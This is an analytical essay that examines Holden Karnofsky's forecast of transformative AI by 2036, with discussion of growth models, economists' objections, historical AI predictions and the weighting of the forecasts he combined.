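Roodman gives a simple example of why growth might accelerate. An economy starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output a year. Over a generation, people reinvest enough to double all four. Doubling labour, capital and skills doubles output. Better technology doubles it again, because everyone can use the same idea at once, so output rises to 4. With four times the output to reinvest, people add four units to each input in the next generation instead of one. Each input triples, from 2 to 6, and output rises ninefold to 36.

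In this example, more output leads to more workers. Davidson argues that this was roughly true for most of history. Better ideas produced more food, more food supported more people, and more people had more ideas. Around 1880 this stopped being true in the richer countries, when families began to have fewer children as incomes rose, a change economists call the demographic transition. Extra output now made people richer and better educated instead of more numerous, and growth in average income in the leading economies settled at about 2% a year.

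Even this steady growth took more and more researchers, because new ideas were getting harder to find. Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that population growth ultimately explains the steady growth since then. If so, income growth should slow as population growth slows over this century. He considers this slowdown the most likely outcome without advanced AI.

AI could restore the link by which more output leads to more workers. If machines can do any job a person can, a society can spend its output on building more of these machines, some of which do research. As an invented example, suppose that output is technology multiplied by the number of workers, that each doubling of technology takes four times as much research as the last, and that the most recent doubling took 25 years.

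| What happens to the number of researchers | That doubling | The next | The one after |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays the same | 25 years | 100 years | 400 years |
| It quadruples every 25 years, whatever happens to output | 25 years | 25 years | 25 years |
| A fixed share of output goes into building AI workers, including researchers | 25 years | about 12 years | about 6 years |

In the last row, each doubling of technology also doubles what a worker produces, so the same share of output adds workers twice as fast. Ideas still get harder to find, but the workforce grows quickly enough to make up for it. The middle row resembles the twentieth century, when research effort grew steadily but did not depend on such a feedback loop.

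Davidson reports that many standard growth models predict explosive growth once capital can replace labour well enough. He puts the chance of it by 2100 at more than 10%, by multiplying a chance of over 30% that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time by a chance of over a third that it then has this effect. (An outline of his appendices gives about 30% overall.)

Davidson's growth forecast has a similar probability to Karnofsky's, but it concerns a different event and allows 64 more years for it to happen. It also isn't further evidence about when AI will arrive, because for that Davidson relied on the survey by Grace and colleagues, Bio Anchors and his own semi-informative priors. Counting his forecast alongside those sources would count the same evidence twice. His report addresses only whether economics gives a good reason to dismiss the other forecasts, and he concludes that it doesn't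 for this century.

### Karnofsky's concession

The claim is harder to defend for 2036. Karnofsky calls the objection from steady growth "a reasonable perspective", and it makes him especially sceptical of forecasts for 2036 and earlier, though he doesn't put a number on his scepticism. His reply about the longer history of growth defends only the later dates. It gives no reason to expect two centuries of steady growth to end within 15 years.

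Davidson's report gives further reasons to doubt an early explosion. For the near future, he puts more weight on the steady trend because its data are more recent and more reliable. He also built a version of the accelerating model that starts from the growth rate of the past 20 years, about 3.5% a year, instead of the much higher rate that Roodman's curve implies. This delays explosive growth by about 40 years, into the 2080s counting from Roodman's median. Based only on the historical record, he trusts this version more than Roodman's.

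Davidson also considers seven tests by the economist William Nordhaus, who looked for early signs of explosive growth in American wages, productivity and investment. Five suggested that the economy was not heading towards it. The other two suggested that it was, but so slowly that explosive growth would begin around 2100. Davidson concludes that such trends count against explosive growth in the next 20 years, a period that runs past 2036.

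The strongest defence of the 2036 claim is that it concerns the arrival of AI powerful enough to transform the world, and explosive growth might come later. Companies would still have to adopt the AI, build machines and reorganise their work, and Davidson cites economists who think a new technology's effects can lag its capabilities by decades. He expects national statistics to give less warning than data on machine learning. Nordhaus's data also ended in 2014, before most of the recent progress in AI. Steady growth is therefore strong evidence against 30% growth in 2036, but weaker evidence against the arrival by then of AI that could eventually cause it.

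How much weaker the case is depends on whether AI replaces workers gradually or all at once. If it happens gradually, the effects should be visible in the economy years beforehand, and their absence in 2021 counted against a date only 15 years away. If a system has to do nearly every step of research before growth changes much, as Karnofsky's account of PASTA suggests, there might be little warning. His concession is sensible on either view, because nobody knew which was right.

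### What the economists objected to

Of the published reviewers of Davidson's report, the economist Ben Jones disagrees with it in the most detail. In *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”*, he praises the report's balance but calls growth of 30% a year "very unlikely".

Jones first disputes Davidson's argument from history, which is that growth has already risen tenfold, from 0.3% to 3%, so another tenfold rise is conceivable. Jones replies that the ratio depends on the starting point. If early growth was 0.03%, it has risen a hundredfold, and if it was zero, the ratio is infinite and the same argument would support any future growth rate. He thinks we can confidently infer from history only that growth can rise by about three percentage points. Davidson accepts that this weakens his argument, but points out that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning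 to rule out the growth that later happened.

Jones then considers what 30% annual growth would involve. Income per person would double about every two and a half years and be roughly a thousand times higher after 25 years (exact compounding gives about 700). American income today is only about a hundred times what a person needs to avoid starving. New technology on that scale would make airports, factories and professional skills obsolete within a few years, and the people who owned or depended on them would try to stop the technology.

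His main objection is that bottlenecks limit growth. In 2018 a farmer in Illinois harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine. But as farming became more productive, food became cheaper, and agriculture shrank from about half of the economy to a couple of percent. People spent more of their money on things that had improved less. Computing followed a similar course, improving by more than 30% a year without speeding up overall growth. Self-driving cars would replace drivers, but a million more of them would not get anyone across town faster. That would require inventing a faster way to travel, and research has its own bottlenecks. If an AI needed a larger particle collider to test its theories, it would have to wait for people to build one.

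The two economists disagreed about how tight these bottlenecks are. They considered a case in which AI makes half of all tasks infinitely productive. In a standard model, output then rises by a factor of

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{1/\rho}$$

where $\rho$ is a negative number that measures how badly each task needs the others. The further it is below zero, the tighter the bottleneck. Davidson used $-\tfrac{1}{2}$, which gives a fourfold increase. Jones said the increase would be only 50%, which in this formula corresponds to a $\rho$ of about $-1.7$. At 30% growth a year, an economy would use up a fourfold increase in a little over five years, but a 50% increase in about 19 months. Even on Davidson's figure, AI would have to keep automating new tasks for explosive growth to last.

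Davidson thought much of the growth could come without new infrastructure, for example from unlimited expert advice or from raising everyone to the living standards of today's rich. Average output was about \$10,000 a person and some people consume over \$1 million a year, so output could grow 30% a year for about 18 years before the average person reached that level. Jones replied that this was a different argument, about inequality and badly governed countries, and that Davidson hadn't explained how AI would fix either. They were somewhat closer by the end, when Jones found a limited period of such growth, perhaps a decade, more plausible than lasting growth, and Davidson agreed that the case weakens as the period gets longer.

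Korinek, in *Comments on GWP Growth*, was more sympathetic to the idea of an AI take-off but doubted that economic statistics would show it. He imagines humans and AIs on two islands. The humans sell oil and buy a few marvellous services, while the AIs' own economy nearly doubles each year. Measured human output grows only modestly, because the services are a small part of what people buy and energy prices keep rising. Ordinary growth figures would therefore not rule out a transformation, which weakens the growth objection. But the scenario also weakens Davidson's case, since AI could transform the world without explosive growth in anything people measure.

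Korinek also warned against extrapolating. Animals stayed tiny for billions of years, he said, and then their size increased faster and faster until the dinosaurs. A curve fitted to that record would predict animals tall enough to touch the moon. When Davidson asked whether growth models could help predict the arrival of transformative AI, Korinek said they couldn't, because they apply only once machines can replace labour, which is the event Karnofsky was trying to date. To predict it, economists would need to see labour becoming steadily easier to replace, and Korinek saw no clear sign of that in the data.

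Davidson also thanks the economist Dietrich Vollrath for comments, and cites arguments from Vollrath's *Fully Grown* among the reasons to expect slower growth. Philip Trammell, who reviewed drafts in depth, later surveyed the theory with Korinek in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (2023). According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), they show that growth can increase dramatically in a range of models.

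That is a much weaker conclusion than saying such growth is likely. Davidson later acknowledged that two of his reviewers, including Ben Jones, thought such growth far less likely than he did. Economists in an earlier survey were even more doubtful, and all of them thought it 90% likely that income growth would average less than 5% a year up to 2100. Davidson replies that nobody had shown them the longer history or mentioned AI, and that most did not consider themselves specialists.

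### Newer models of automated research

*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct recent work on the theory. Because it comes from Davidson himself, with Korinek among his co-authors, it is more a development of the 2021 argument than an independent check on it. The paper models several kinds of research that help one another. Better software might speed up research on chips, for instance, and better chips might speed up research on software. Higher output also pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if these effects together outweigh the increasing difficulty of finding ideas.

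In a simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, full automation of software research and only 5% automation in other sectors lead to unbounded growth within six years. This strengthens the premise that AI could set off explosive growth, because it suggests machines need not take over most of the economy first. It also makes PASTA more plausible as a cause of rapid change than a reader of the 2021 reviews might have thought. But the simulation starts by assuming that AI can do all software research, so it doesn't support any particular date for that achievement.

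Other economists expect much slower change. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a preliminary paper, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti (2026) find that within individual tasks in the American economy, the productivity of machines has grown at least three percentage points a year faster than that of workers. On their account, automation explains around half of past growth, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), but overall growth did not accelerate because the tasks that machines couldn't do limited it. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, reports their estimate that AI would make output just 4% higher by 2040, with an explosion in growth perhaps detectable some time after 2100. Their fastest scenario, as described in Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), reaches growth of 13% in 2040,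 less than half the threshold for explosive growth.

Davidson and colleagues also include bottlenecks in their model, and find that these do not prevent an explosion if automation spreads to new tasks quickly enough. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how fast automation will spread. Jones, writing alone in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), argues that growth speeds up only after machines do the vast majority of the tasks that hold it back, which delays the large gains. Nobody has settled the matter with data, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists estimating the condition for self-sustaining acceleration, including economic feedback, as future work.

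### Why this century?

The second objection is that, by definition, very few centuries can be the most important one. Karnofsky says this is close to what made him most hesitant in the past. Humans have existed for between 500 and 50,000 centuries, depending on who counts as human. If the future is about as long as the past, a given century has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. If civilisation lasts for billions of years, the chance falls below 1 in 10 million. Karnofsky claims a 15–30% chance for our century.

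He replies that a long future would make people alive today some of the earliest humans, and that events in early centuries are more likely to shape the rest. Suppose humanity has a 10% chance of launching a stable, galaxy-wide civilisation in the next 100 centuries. Each of those centuries then has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being the one when it happens. His claim is still more than a hundred times higher than that, so he adds other signs that the present is unusual. The world economy has grown more in the last two centuries than in all earlier history, and it can't keep growing at its present rate for more than about another 80 centuries. AI research is less than a century old. He also distrusts any argument that would lead people living in the most important century to conclude that they weren't.

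This is a reasonable defence of taking the century seriously, but it gives little reason to single out the next 15 years. Two centuries of rapid growth make 2021–2036 no more special than 1921–1936. The original objection doesn't quite fit the 2036 claim either, since transformative AI need not lead to a galaxy-wide civilisation. A closer comparison is with earlier changes of the same size. There have been two in roughly 10,000 years, the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which would give a randomly chosen 15-year period about a 0.3% chance of containing one. Of Karnofsky's signs, the youth of AI research best explains why these 15 years might be different, but the semi-informative prior already accounts for it.

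### The record of AI predictions

The last objection is that enthusiasts have always said human-level AI was close. Luke Muehlhauser's study for Open Philanthropy, which Karnofsky quotes at length, found instead that over-optimism peaked between 1956 and 1973, and that later accounts often exaggerate even that peak. After about 1973, few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility, partly because the earlier failure had made them cautious. The excitement of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs for narrow commercial tasks, and had little to do with human-level AI.

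Karnofsky concludes that there was one period of inflated expectations, and that it doesn't justify a massive burden of proof for careful estimates made today. This is a good answer to the charge of constant false alarms. Muehlhauser admits it would have been hard to know better at the time. He guesses that the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's criticisms of early AI would have persuaded him, but he can't be confident.

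The record is less reassuring for a 15-year forecast, however. If few experts after 1973 expected human-level AI in the medium term, the first period is the main example of a time when many did, and they were wrong. One failure is a small sample, and a chance of just over 10% is a much more modest claim than theirs. But the study gives no example of experts correctly predicting a breakthrough of this size a decade or two ahead, so it doesn't give a reason to believe the 2036 claim, although it does remove a reason to distrust it.

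## How the inputs were combined, and how much each one weighed

Karnofsky based three probabilities on a survey, a calculation, a prior and several studies of history. He published no weights or formula, and says only that he reached his conclusion by considering the reports together. But he also commented on each input, and his comments are clear enough to rank the inputs and to estimate how far his preference for caution lowered the result.

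### A ranking in his own words

Karnofsky ranks Bio Anchors first, calling it "the forecast I find most informative". He prefers it to forecasts that restate somebody's feeling about whether AI seems close, because its assumptions are explicit. But in the same post he counts the method's complexity against it, says that nobody should consider its forecasts highly reliable, and trusts it less than models of the climate or of the spread of COVID-19.

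Karnofsky gave much less weight to the survey by Grace and colleagues. He used it to check that his probabilities were not far from what the field expected, so disagreement could have worried him, but agreement added little. He suspected that many answers were careless, and he doubted that people who build AI systems are the right people to ask. He compared relying on them to relying on solar or oil companies for forecasts of climate change, since they know part of the subject but forecasting is a different activity.

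Karnofsky used Davidson's prior and the growth reports to set the burden of proof, and did not average them into his forecast. He describes Davidson's probabilities as lower than his own, "but not much lower", and concludes that the evidence about AI doesn't have to be enormously strong. That description is fair for 2036, where Davidson gives 8% and Karnofsky gives more than 10%. It understates the gap for 2060, where Davidson gives 13% and Karnofsky 50%, and for 2100, where Davidson gives 20% and Karnofsky two thirds.

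He then lowered the result because he generally prefers to be cautious. He quantified this reduction only once, for 2060, when he lowered a natural reading of 60–65% to 50%, which divides the odds by 1.5 to 1.9. Dividing the Bio Anchors odds by the same amount would lower its 18% for 2036 to 11–13% and its 80% for 2100 to 68–73%. Both results are close to his published figures, so "Bio Anchors with a deduction for caution" is a reasonable short model of his forecast.

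Karnofsky thought Bio Anchors was probably too conservative, and that it understated the chance of transformative AI by 2036 "a bit". Cotra's trends might miss a feedback loop in which profitable AI products attract investment, which improves chips and algorithms, which leads to more profitable products. Karnofsky's own scepticism about early dates lowered his estimate, but he gave no number for either adjustment.

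Karnofsky says his preference for caution is related to the burden-of-proof arguments. A reader who averages Davidson's 8% with the other forecasts and then lowers the result further for caution may therefore count the same reason twice.

### What "non-trust-based" leaves out

In his December 2021 reply to Yudkowsky, Karnofsky described Bio Anchors slightly differently, as the "biggest non-trust-based input" into his thinking about dates. He therefore ranked it above the other arguments he could examine for himself, but not necessarily above the opinions of people he trusted. He never said how much those opinions counted.

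Judgments about whom to trust may have counted for a lot. In *Minimal-trust investigations*, Karnofsky estimates that 99% of what he believes rests on trust of some form, and he considers this unavoidable. Sometimes he suspends trust and studies one narrow question until he can keep up with the experts on it. When he did this for mosquito nets at GiveWell, he read the original trials and found that some had included daily or weekly visits to check that people used the nets, which modern charities don't make. He also visited distributions and asked charities for their data. Because such work takes so long, he usually does it for a small part of a subject, looks for people who reason well about that part, and trusts them on the rest.

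That essay lists AI among the fields where he wished he had time for such an investigation. He wanted to build a model himself and reproduce an important experimental result. By his own demanding standard, he had not investigated AI with minimal trust, and even Bio Anchors required him to trust Cotra's estimates of training costs and Carlsmith's estimate of the brain's computing power. "Non-trust-based" can mean at most that he could follow the argument and judge its steps.

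The people Karnofsky trusted included AI researchers. He mentions knowing some who find the 2036 scenarios in Bio Anchors more than plausible and think the enormous training runs are unnecessary. He also recalls that he and his colleagues first got their ideas about this century mostly, and perhaps entirely, from other people. On many factual points, they relied on their impression of what others who had thought hard about the subject believed. Nothing he published shows what his estimate would have been without the private opinions.

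This matters more for 2036 than for the later dates. In 2016, before Bio Anchors existed, he estimated a chance of at least 10%, mainly because he trusted three technical advisers. If he still gave similar weight to such advisers in 2021, Bio Anchors may have made him more confident in an estimate he would have held anyway.

### A reconstruction from 2022

Vasco Grilo and Simon Holm tried to test the combination numerically in *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky’s AI timelines*, a 2022 entry in a contest for constructive criticism. They used the survey, Bio Anchors and Davidson's prior, the three inputs that forecast a year. They first read the probabilities from each source themselves, and got 25% by 2036 and 69% by 2100 from the survey, 18% and 80% from Bio Anchors, and 8% and 18% from Davidson's prior. They judged these close enough to Karnofsky's readings to say that he had represented the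 reports accurately.

They then fitted two kinds of curve through each pair of points. One was a lognormal distribution, which is a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The other was a loguniform distribution, which spreads the probability evenly on that scale between an earliest and a latest year. For the weights, they used the variance of each lognormal curve, a measure of how widely it spreads:

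$$w_i = \frac{1/\sigma_i^2}{\sum_j 1/\sigma_j^2}$$

$\sigma_i$ is the spread (standard deviation) of curve $i$, so a curve half as wide gets four times the weight. The spreads in this table are in years and are recalculated from the two points on each curve. The resulting weights match the published ones to within about a point.

| Input | By 2036 | By 2100 | Spread of the curve | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
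| Survey | 25% | 69% | about 55 years | 30% |
| Bio Anchors | 18% | 80% | about 36 years | 65% |
| Semi-informative priors | 8% | 18% | about 131 years | 5% |

These weights match Karnofsky's ranking, but they aren't evidence for it. The formula gives more weight to forecasts that are more confident about the date, whether or not that confidence is justified. Bio Anchors gets 65% because it puts 62 percentage points of probability between 2036 and 2100, which makes its curve narrow. Davidson's prior puts only 10 points there, so its curve is very wide and it gets 5%. A careless forecaster who was certain that transformative AI would arrive in 2070 would outweigh all three inputs.

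Grilo and Holm combined the curves in four ways:

| Method | By 2036 | By 2060 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average of the lognormal curves | 19% | 39% | 74% |
| Weighted average of the loguniform curves | 19% | 40% | 74% |
| Lognormal curves pooled as independent measurements | 8% | 27% | 77% |
| Overlap of the loguniform ranges | 18% | 41% | 80% |

Their results for 2036, including those from the separate inputs, range from 8% to 25%. They considered this consistent with Karnofsky's "more than 10%", although one of their four combinations is below 10%.

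The method that produced that 8% assumes that the forecasts' errors are unrelated, as they might be if three people measured the same table. Unrelated errors partly cancel, so the combined estimate is more precise than any single one. Applied to the three forecasts, the method gives a curve centred on about 2078 with a spread of about 30 years. This curve is narrower than any of the three, so its early tail is thinner and leaves little probability of transformative AI by 2036. But nobody in 2021 knew how hard transformative AI would be to build, and errors that come from the same gap in knowledge don't cancel. Combining the forecasts therefore doesn't justify a more precise date than the best of them, and the low figure is weak evidence against the claim.

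The overlap method keeps only the years that lie inside all three ranges. The Bio Anchors range lies wholly inside the other two, so the combined forecast is the same as the Bio Anchors forecast.

Their results for 2060 are lower than Karnofsky's 50% under every method, which seems to be largely because of how they fitted the curves. Their published figures match a fit that uses the logarithm of the calendar year (2036 or 2100) instead of the logarithm of the number of years from 2021. This makes the lognormal almost a normal distribution over calendar years, and the survey's curve puts about 17% of its probability before 2021. Counting years from 2021 would give 50% by 2060 for the survey and 54% for Bio Anchors, much closer to those sources' own forecasts (arithmetic). It would not change the results for 2036 and 2100 or the weights.

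Grilo and Holm described the exercise as a "sense check" and concluded that Karnofsky's predictions seemed reasonable. They asked him to explain how he derived them, for instance by saying, in numbers or words, how much weight he gave each source and by describing any influences outside the table. They also wanted a clearer definition of transformative AI, so that people could compare the forecast with others and eventually check it. He could have listed several criteria, as the forecasting website Metaculus does for AGI, or chosen a single condition, as Cotra did.

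They thought Karnofsky had balanced breadth and brevity well in choosing sources, but suggested adding other surveys and the Metaculus forecasts, and wondered whether he had missed research in Chinese. On the day he published his summary, the Metaculus median for AGI was 2055, five years earlier than his own median for transformative AI. By late May 2022, the Metaculus median was 2040. Because the Metaculus dates were earlier than his, they thought his forecast was more likely to make informed readers expect AI later than to encourage a race.

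Karnofsky acted on one recommendation from an earlier version of the study by adding a note that Muehlhauser's review of past forecasts had not been reviewed by experts. His post still gives no weights for the inputs.

### Trying other weights

Karnofsky gave no weights, but a reader can still work out which weights would bring the combined probability down to 10% or less. The calculations below use the central figures for 2036, which are 20% from the survey, 18% from Bio Anchors and 8% from Davidson's prior. Open Philanthropy did not publish these calculations.

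Equal weights give an average of about 15%. Another common method averages the logarithms of the odds, which amounts to multiplying the three odds and taking the cube root:

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{0.20}{0.80} \times \frac{0.18}{0.82} \times \frac{0.08}{0.92}\right)^{1/3} \approx 0.168$$

This gives $p \approx 14\%$.

The ordinary average falls below 10% only if a reader trusts the prior far more than the other two inputs. If the prior has weight $w$ and the other two share the rest equally, the average is $19 - 11w$ percent, which is below 10% only when $w$ is more than about 82%. Someone could give the prior that much weight because they think surveys and brain comparisons are nearly worthless, but the 2036 claim would then rest almost entirely on a model that excludes knowledge of what AI systems can do.

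The figures are less certain than the weights. Each row of the next table replaces one or two of the central figures with others that the sources also support. The last column uses Grilo and Holm's weights of 30%, 65% and 5%.

| Change to the inputs | Equal weights | Equal weights, log-odds | 30/65/5 weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 14% | 18% |
| Bio Anchors at Cotra's low end (2%) | 10% | 7% | 8% |
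| Bio Anchors at Cotra's high end (45%) | 24% | 21% | 36% |
| Survey question about all occupations (10%) | 12% | 11% | 15% |
| Prior at Davidson's low end (1%) | 13% | 8% | 18% |
| Survey at 10% and prior at 1% | 9.7% | 6% | 15% |

With equal weights, replacing 18% with Cotra's 2% lowers the average to exactly 10%, which no longer satisfies "more than 10%". If Bio Anchors gets most of the weight, the changes to the other two inputs hardly matter, but the claim fails once the Bio Anchors figure drops below about 5.5%. The more a reader shares Karnofsky's view of which input is best, the more the 2036 claim depends on that input alone.

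Cotra's low end is a hard test of the claim, however. A commenter on *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky’s AI timelines* points out that her 2% to 45% range is not a formal confidence interval. The 2% row shows how much the claim relies on Bio Anchors, but not how likely that figure is to be right.

The two kinds of average differ most when one input is very low. An ordinary average suits someone who thinks one of the forecasts is right but can't tell which, so a very low forecast lowers the result only in proportion to its weight. Averaging log-odds lets the same forecast lower the result much more.

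The choice of averaging method affects the growth objection, which isn't in the table because it has no figure. Suppose a fourth forecaster gives transformative AI a 1% chance by 2036 because growth has been steady for two centuries. The ordinary average of the four forecasts is still about 12%, but the log-odds average is 8%. With her forecast included, Karnofsky's claim of a more than 10% chance holds only if the reader assumes she could be wrong like any other forecaster, and doesn't take her confidence as a sign that she knows something.

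### Beside the figures for 2060 and 2100

Karnofsky's other two probabilities provide a different check, because all three should come from one consistent view. If the chance of transformative AI were the same every year and reached 50% by 2060, it would be about 1.8% a year. The chance by 2036 would then be

$$1 - 0.5^{15/39} \approx 23\%$$

"More than 10%" would be an accurate but odd way to describe a 23% chance. Either 10% is a loose lower bound, or Karnofsky expected the yearly chance to rise.

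A rising yearly chance of transformative AI makes sense if computation is the main obstacle, since computation gets cheaper each year. The yearly chance rises in Bio Anchors, where Cotra's best guess was 18% by 2036, compared with about 27% if a constant yearly chance reached 50% by 2055. Karnofsky's median was also about five years later than the one he reports for Bio Anchors. If the whole curve moved five years later, its 2031 figure would become the 2036 figure. That figure is about 10%, judging by Epoch AI's reading of 8% by 2030. So someone who accepted Cotra's curve with a five-year delay could consistently give both "more than 10%" by 2036 and 50% by 2060.

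Other remarks by Karnofsky imply that his real estimate was higher. He says he could sympathise with probabilities of 10–50% for 2036, 25–75% for 2060, and from one third to 90% for 2100. Measured in log-odds, his published figures for 2060 and 2100 are almost exactly in the middle of their ranges, but his figure for 2036 is at the bottom. The middle of the 2036 range, also in log-odds, would be 25%. He probably didn't centre the ranges on his estimates in this way, so this doesn't prove that he believed 25%.

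Karnofsky's figure for 2100 also suggests that he gave Davidson's prior little weight. A weighted average of the survey, Bio Anchors and the prior, based on the figures in his table for that year, matches his two thirds only if the prior has a weight of about 15%. The same weights give about 17% for 2036. His stated scepticism about early dates could explain the gap between 17% and 10%, or he may have chosen a threshold he felt sure of. He gave no central estimate for 2036 in these posts, so a reader can't tell which.

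### Shared authors and shared assumptions

The three numerical forecasts are all near or above 10%, and their agreement would be stronger evidence if they had been made independently. Six of the nine pieces behind Karnofsky's table came from Open Philanthropy, where Cotra and Davidson were colleagues. Of the three forecasts, only the survey came from outside the organization.

Shared authorship is a reason to look for shared mistakes, and Davidson's forecast borrows biological comparisons that another of the three forecasts also uses. Without them, his 8% would be about 5%. If the comparisons are misleading, both forecasts are too high. Replacing 8% with 5% lowers the equal-weight average only from 15% to about 14%, so the overlap has little direct effect on the average, but it does more to weaken the impression that separate methods agree.

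Karnofsky had met a worse case of this problem in his work on mosquito nets. People told him that malaria fell wherever charities handed out nets, and cited data to prove it. He found that in at least one case the data were estimates, produced by assuming that malaria would be lower where there were more nets. Counting the prior and Bio Anchors as two fully separate pieces of evidence is a milder version of the same mistake. It is milder because Cotra's figures don't depend on Davidson's, so the AI forecasts are not circular in the way the malaria estimates were.

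How much the overlap matters depends on the method of combination. Pooling the curves as independent measurements gave Grilo and Holm 8%. Now suppose that a reader starts from Davidson's 8% and treats the survey and Bio Anchors as two unrelated pieces of evidence, each strong enough alone to raise the probability to its own figure. The survey then multiplies the odds by about 2.9 and Bio Anchors by about 2.5. The starting odds are 0.087, so the result is

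$$0.087 \times 2.9 \times 2.5 \approx 0.63$$

or about 39%. If the two sources reflect exactly the same evidence, the second adds nothing and the probability stays near 20%. Assuming independence thus gives 8% with one method and 39% with the other, and since the sources are partly dependent, neither is a good estimate. Karnofsky's talk of a starting point and further evidence resembles the second method, but his cautious figure suggests that he did not multiply the evidence in this way.

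### Different events under one heading

Karnofsky's table lists all the probabilities under the heading "transformative AI", although the sources forecast different things. The survey figure is for HLMI, and Davidson's is for AGI. Cotra's Bio Anchors forecasts AI that would raise world growth to 20–30% a year if used everywhere it was profitable, according to Grilo and Holm.

Karnofsky replies in a footnote that the table simplifies, and that every probability in it refers to something at least as capable as PASTA. The figures should understate the probability of PASTA, because a harder milestone can't be more likely by a given date than an easier one that it includes, but he doesn't think this is "a major issue".

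The reply is most convincing for the survey, because HLMI includes every task in research. It is less certain for AGI, because Davidson's definition covers only cognitive tasks and some research requires physical work in a laboratory. Grilo and Holm noticed that this definition puts less emphasis on physical machines, but thought AGI would still bring PASTA. They mostly accepted the reply and asked why the difference was not a major issue. If PASTA is likely to come much earlier than HLMI or AGI, the table could greatly understate its chances. They added that PASTA might be more demanding than AGI as Metaculus defines it, in which case a forecast based on that definition would not understate the chance of PASTA.

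Cotra's 18% in Bio Anchors covers only the computation. The milestone may make this figure too low, but the steps she left out may make it too high. Karnofsky's footnote deals only with the milestone, so his claim that the figures lean low is least secure for Bio Anchors, the input he relied on most.

### Different starting years

The survey respondents answered in mid-2016, so their 20% covers 20 years. Cotra wrote in 2020. Davidson's 8% runs from the end of 2020, and Epoch AI explicitly describes it as the probability of AGI by 2036 given that nobody has built it yet. Karnofsky made his claim in August 2021 and compared it with all three figures without adjusting them.

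Only the survey needs much correction. By 2021, five of its 20 years had passed without HLMI, and whatever probability the respondents had put on those years was gone. The survey's average curve reaches 10% after nine years, so a straight line puts about 5.5% in the first five. Removing that and rescaling the rest gives

$$\frac{20 - 5.5}{100 - 5.5} \approx 15\%$$

for the remaining 15 years. The equal-weight average of the three inputs then falls from about 15% to about 14%. This correction assumes that the respondents learned nothing from those five years except that HLMI had not arrived. They had also seen the arrival of GPT-3, and many of them may have raised their estimates because of it.

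## How outside readers received the claim

Karnofsky expected many readers to follow his arguments and still feel uneasy, wondering why experts don't say so if the chance of transformative AI by 2036 is above 10%. He gave much of his summary post to this question. He wrote that the claim doesn't contradict any expert consensus, since AI researchers gave similar probabilities when Grace and colleagues surveyed them. But he also said it lacks an "active, robust expert consensus" of the kind that supports action on climate change.

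He blamed the lack of a field, because forecasting when transformative AI will arrive takes some knowledge of AI, neuroscience, animal behaviour, probability, growth economics and history, and no job or degree covers all of these. He also doubted that the subject would fit naturally in universities. It seemed to him less like academic research, such as political scientists' work on how governments and voters interact, than like trading shares or the election model at the website FiveThirtyEight, which was meant only to predict the winner. He noted, though, that climate scientists do put a lot of work into forecasts.

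Karnofsky imagined a sceptic who wanted to wait until hundreds or thousands of experts had criticised one another's work and reached agreement. He agreed with the sceptic that the people discussing these questions were too few, too alike and too insular. He disagreed only with the conclusion that everyone else should wait, and gave three reasons.

### Reasons to act and reasons to believe

His first reason is that there may not be time to wait for a mature field, which could take decades to form, and each extra year of preparation is valuable. He compares the situation to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, when the best available analyses pointed to something big but institutions had no routine for dealing with it. He also imagines a world in which greenhouse gas emissions had only recently begun to rise and climate science did not exist. In that world, he argues, it would be a bad idea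 to wait decades for a field of climate science to develop before cutting emissions.

This argument is about the harm of delay. If the stakes are high enough and early work takes few resources, it justifies acting on a 3% chance as well as on a 15% chance, so the argument can't be used to decide which figure is right.

His second reason is Cunningham's Law, the joke that the best way to get a right answer is to post a wrong one. Somebody might have a devastating counterargument but find the subject too silly to discuss. If the hypothesis became better known, that person would be more likely to speak up. So even someone who only wanted to disprove the hypothesis should want it to get more attention.

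Surviving criticism is some evidence for a claim, and how much depends on how likely the critics were to find a flaw. Suppose that if the argument had a fatal flaw, the scrutiny so far would have exposed it with probability $q$. If no flaw has turned up, the odds that the argument is sound rise by a factor of

$$\frac{1}{1-q}$$

The odds double if $q$ is 50% but rise by only about 11% if it is 10%. In August 2021, the scrutiny came mostly from specialists reading separate reports, so $q$ was probably low for any flaw in how Karnofsky combined them, though publishing the series was a way to raise it later.

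The third reason is that such general scepticism would block true ideas along with false ones. When Karnofsky worked at GiveWell, people told him that he couldn't always ask for randomised trials, because some of the best ways to do good are less obvious and would never pass that test. He came to think that, whatever standard of evidence people use, they should ask when it would fail them. Someone who ignores every idea without a consensus behind it will never be among the first to notice an important one, and if everyone did the same, it is hard to see how any idea could become accepted. He was willing to run some risk of fooling himself to avoid missing such ideas.

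That is a fair reply to anyone who rejects the claim only because experts haven't endorsed it. But it applies equally to every other fringe idea, and most of those are wrong, so it can't raise the probability. Karnofsky's three reasons are much better reasons to spend money and attention on a 10% chance than to believe the chance is 10%. He more or less presents them that way, since he introduces them by asking whether people should be willing to act in the meantime.

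### Who wrote the evidence and who checked it

The complaint about insularity also applies to Holden Karnofsky's evidence, because his own organisation, Open Philanthropy, produced six of the nine pieces in his table and helped fund a seventh, the survey.

Outside specialists reviewed most of the reports behind the claim, but not Roodman's projection or Muehlhauser's history of AI forecasts. Davidson's growth report, which they did review, uses much of Roodman's analysis. Carlsmith's brain report came before Open Philanthropy began publishing such reviews, so the organisation instead published notes on more than 20 conversations with experts.

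Karnofsky acknowledges that some reviewers disagreed significantly with the reports, but adds that none of their points seemed to show a report contradicting a clear consensus of experts or of the literature. This is an easy test to pass, because he had just said that no consensus existed on the subject.

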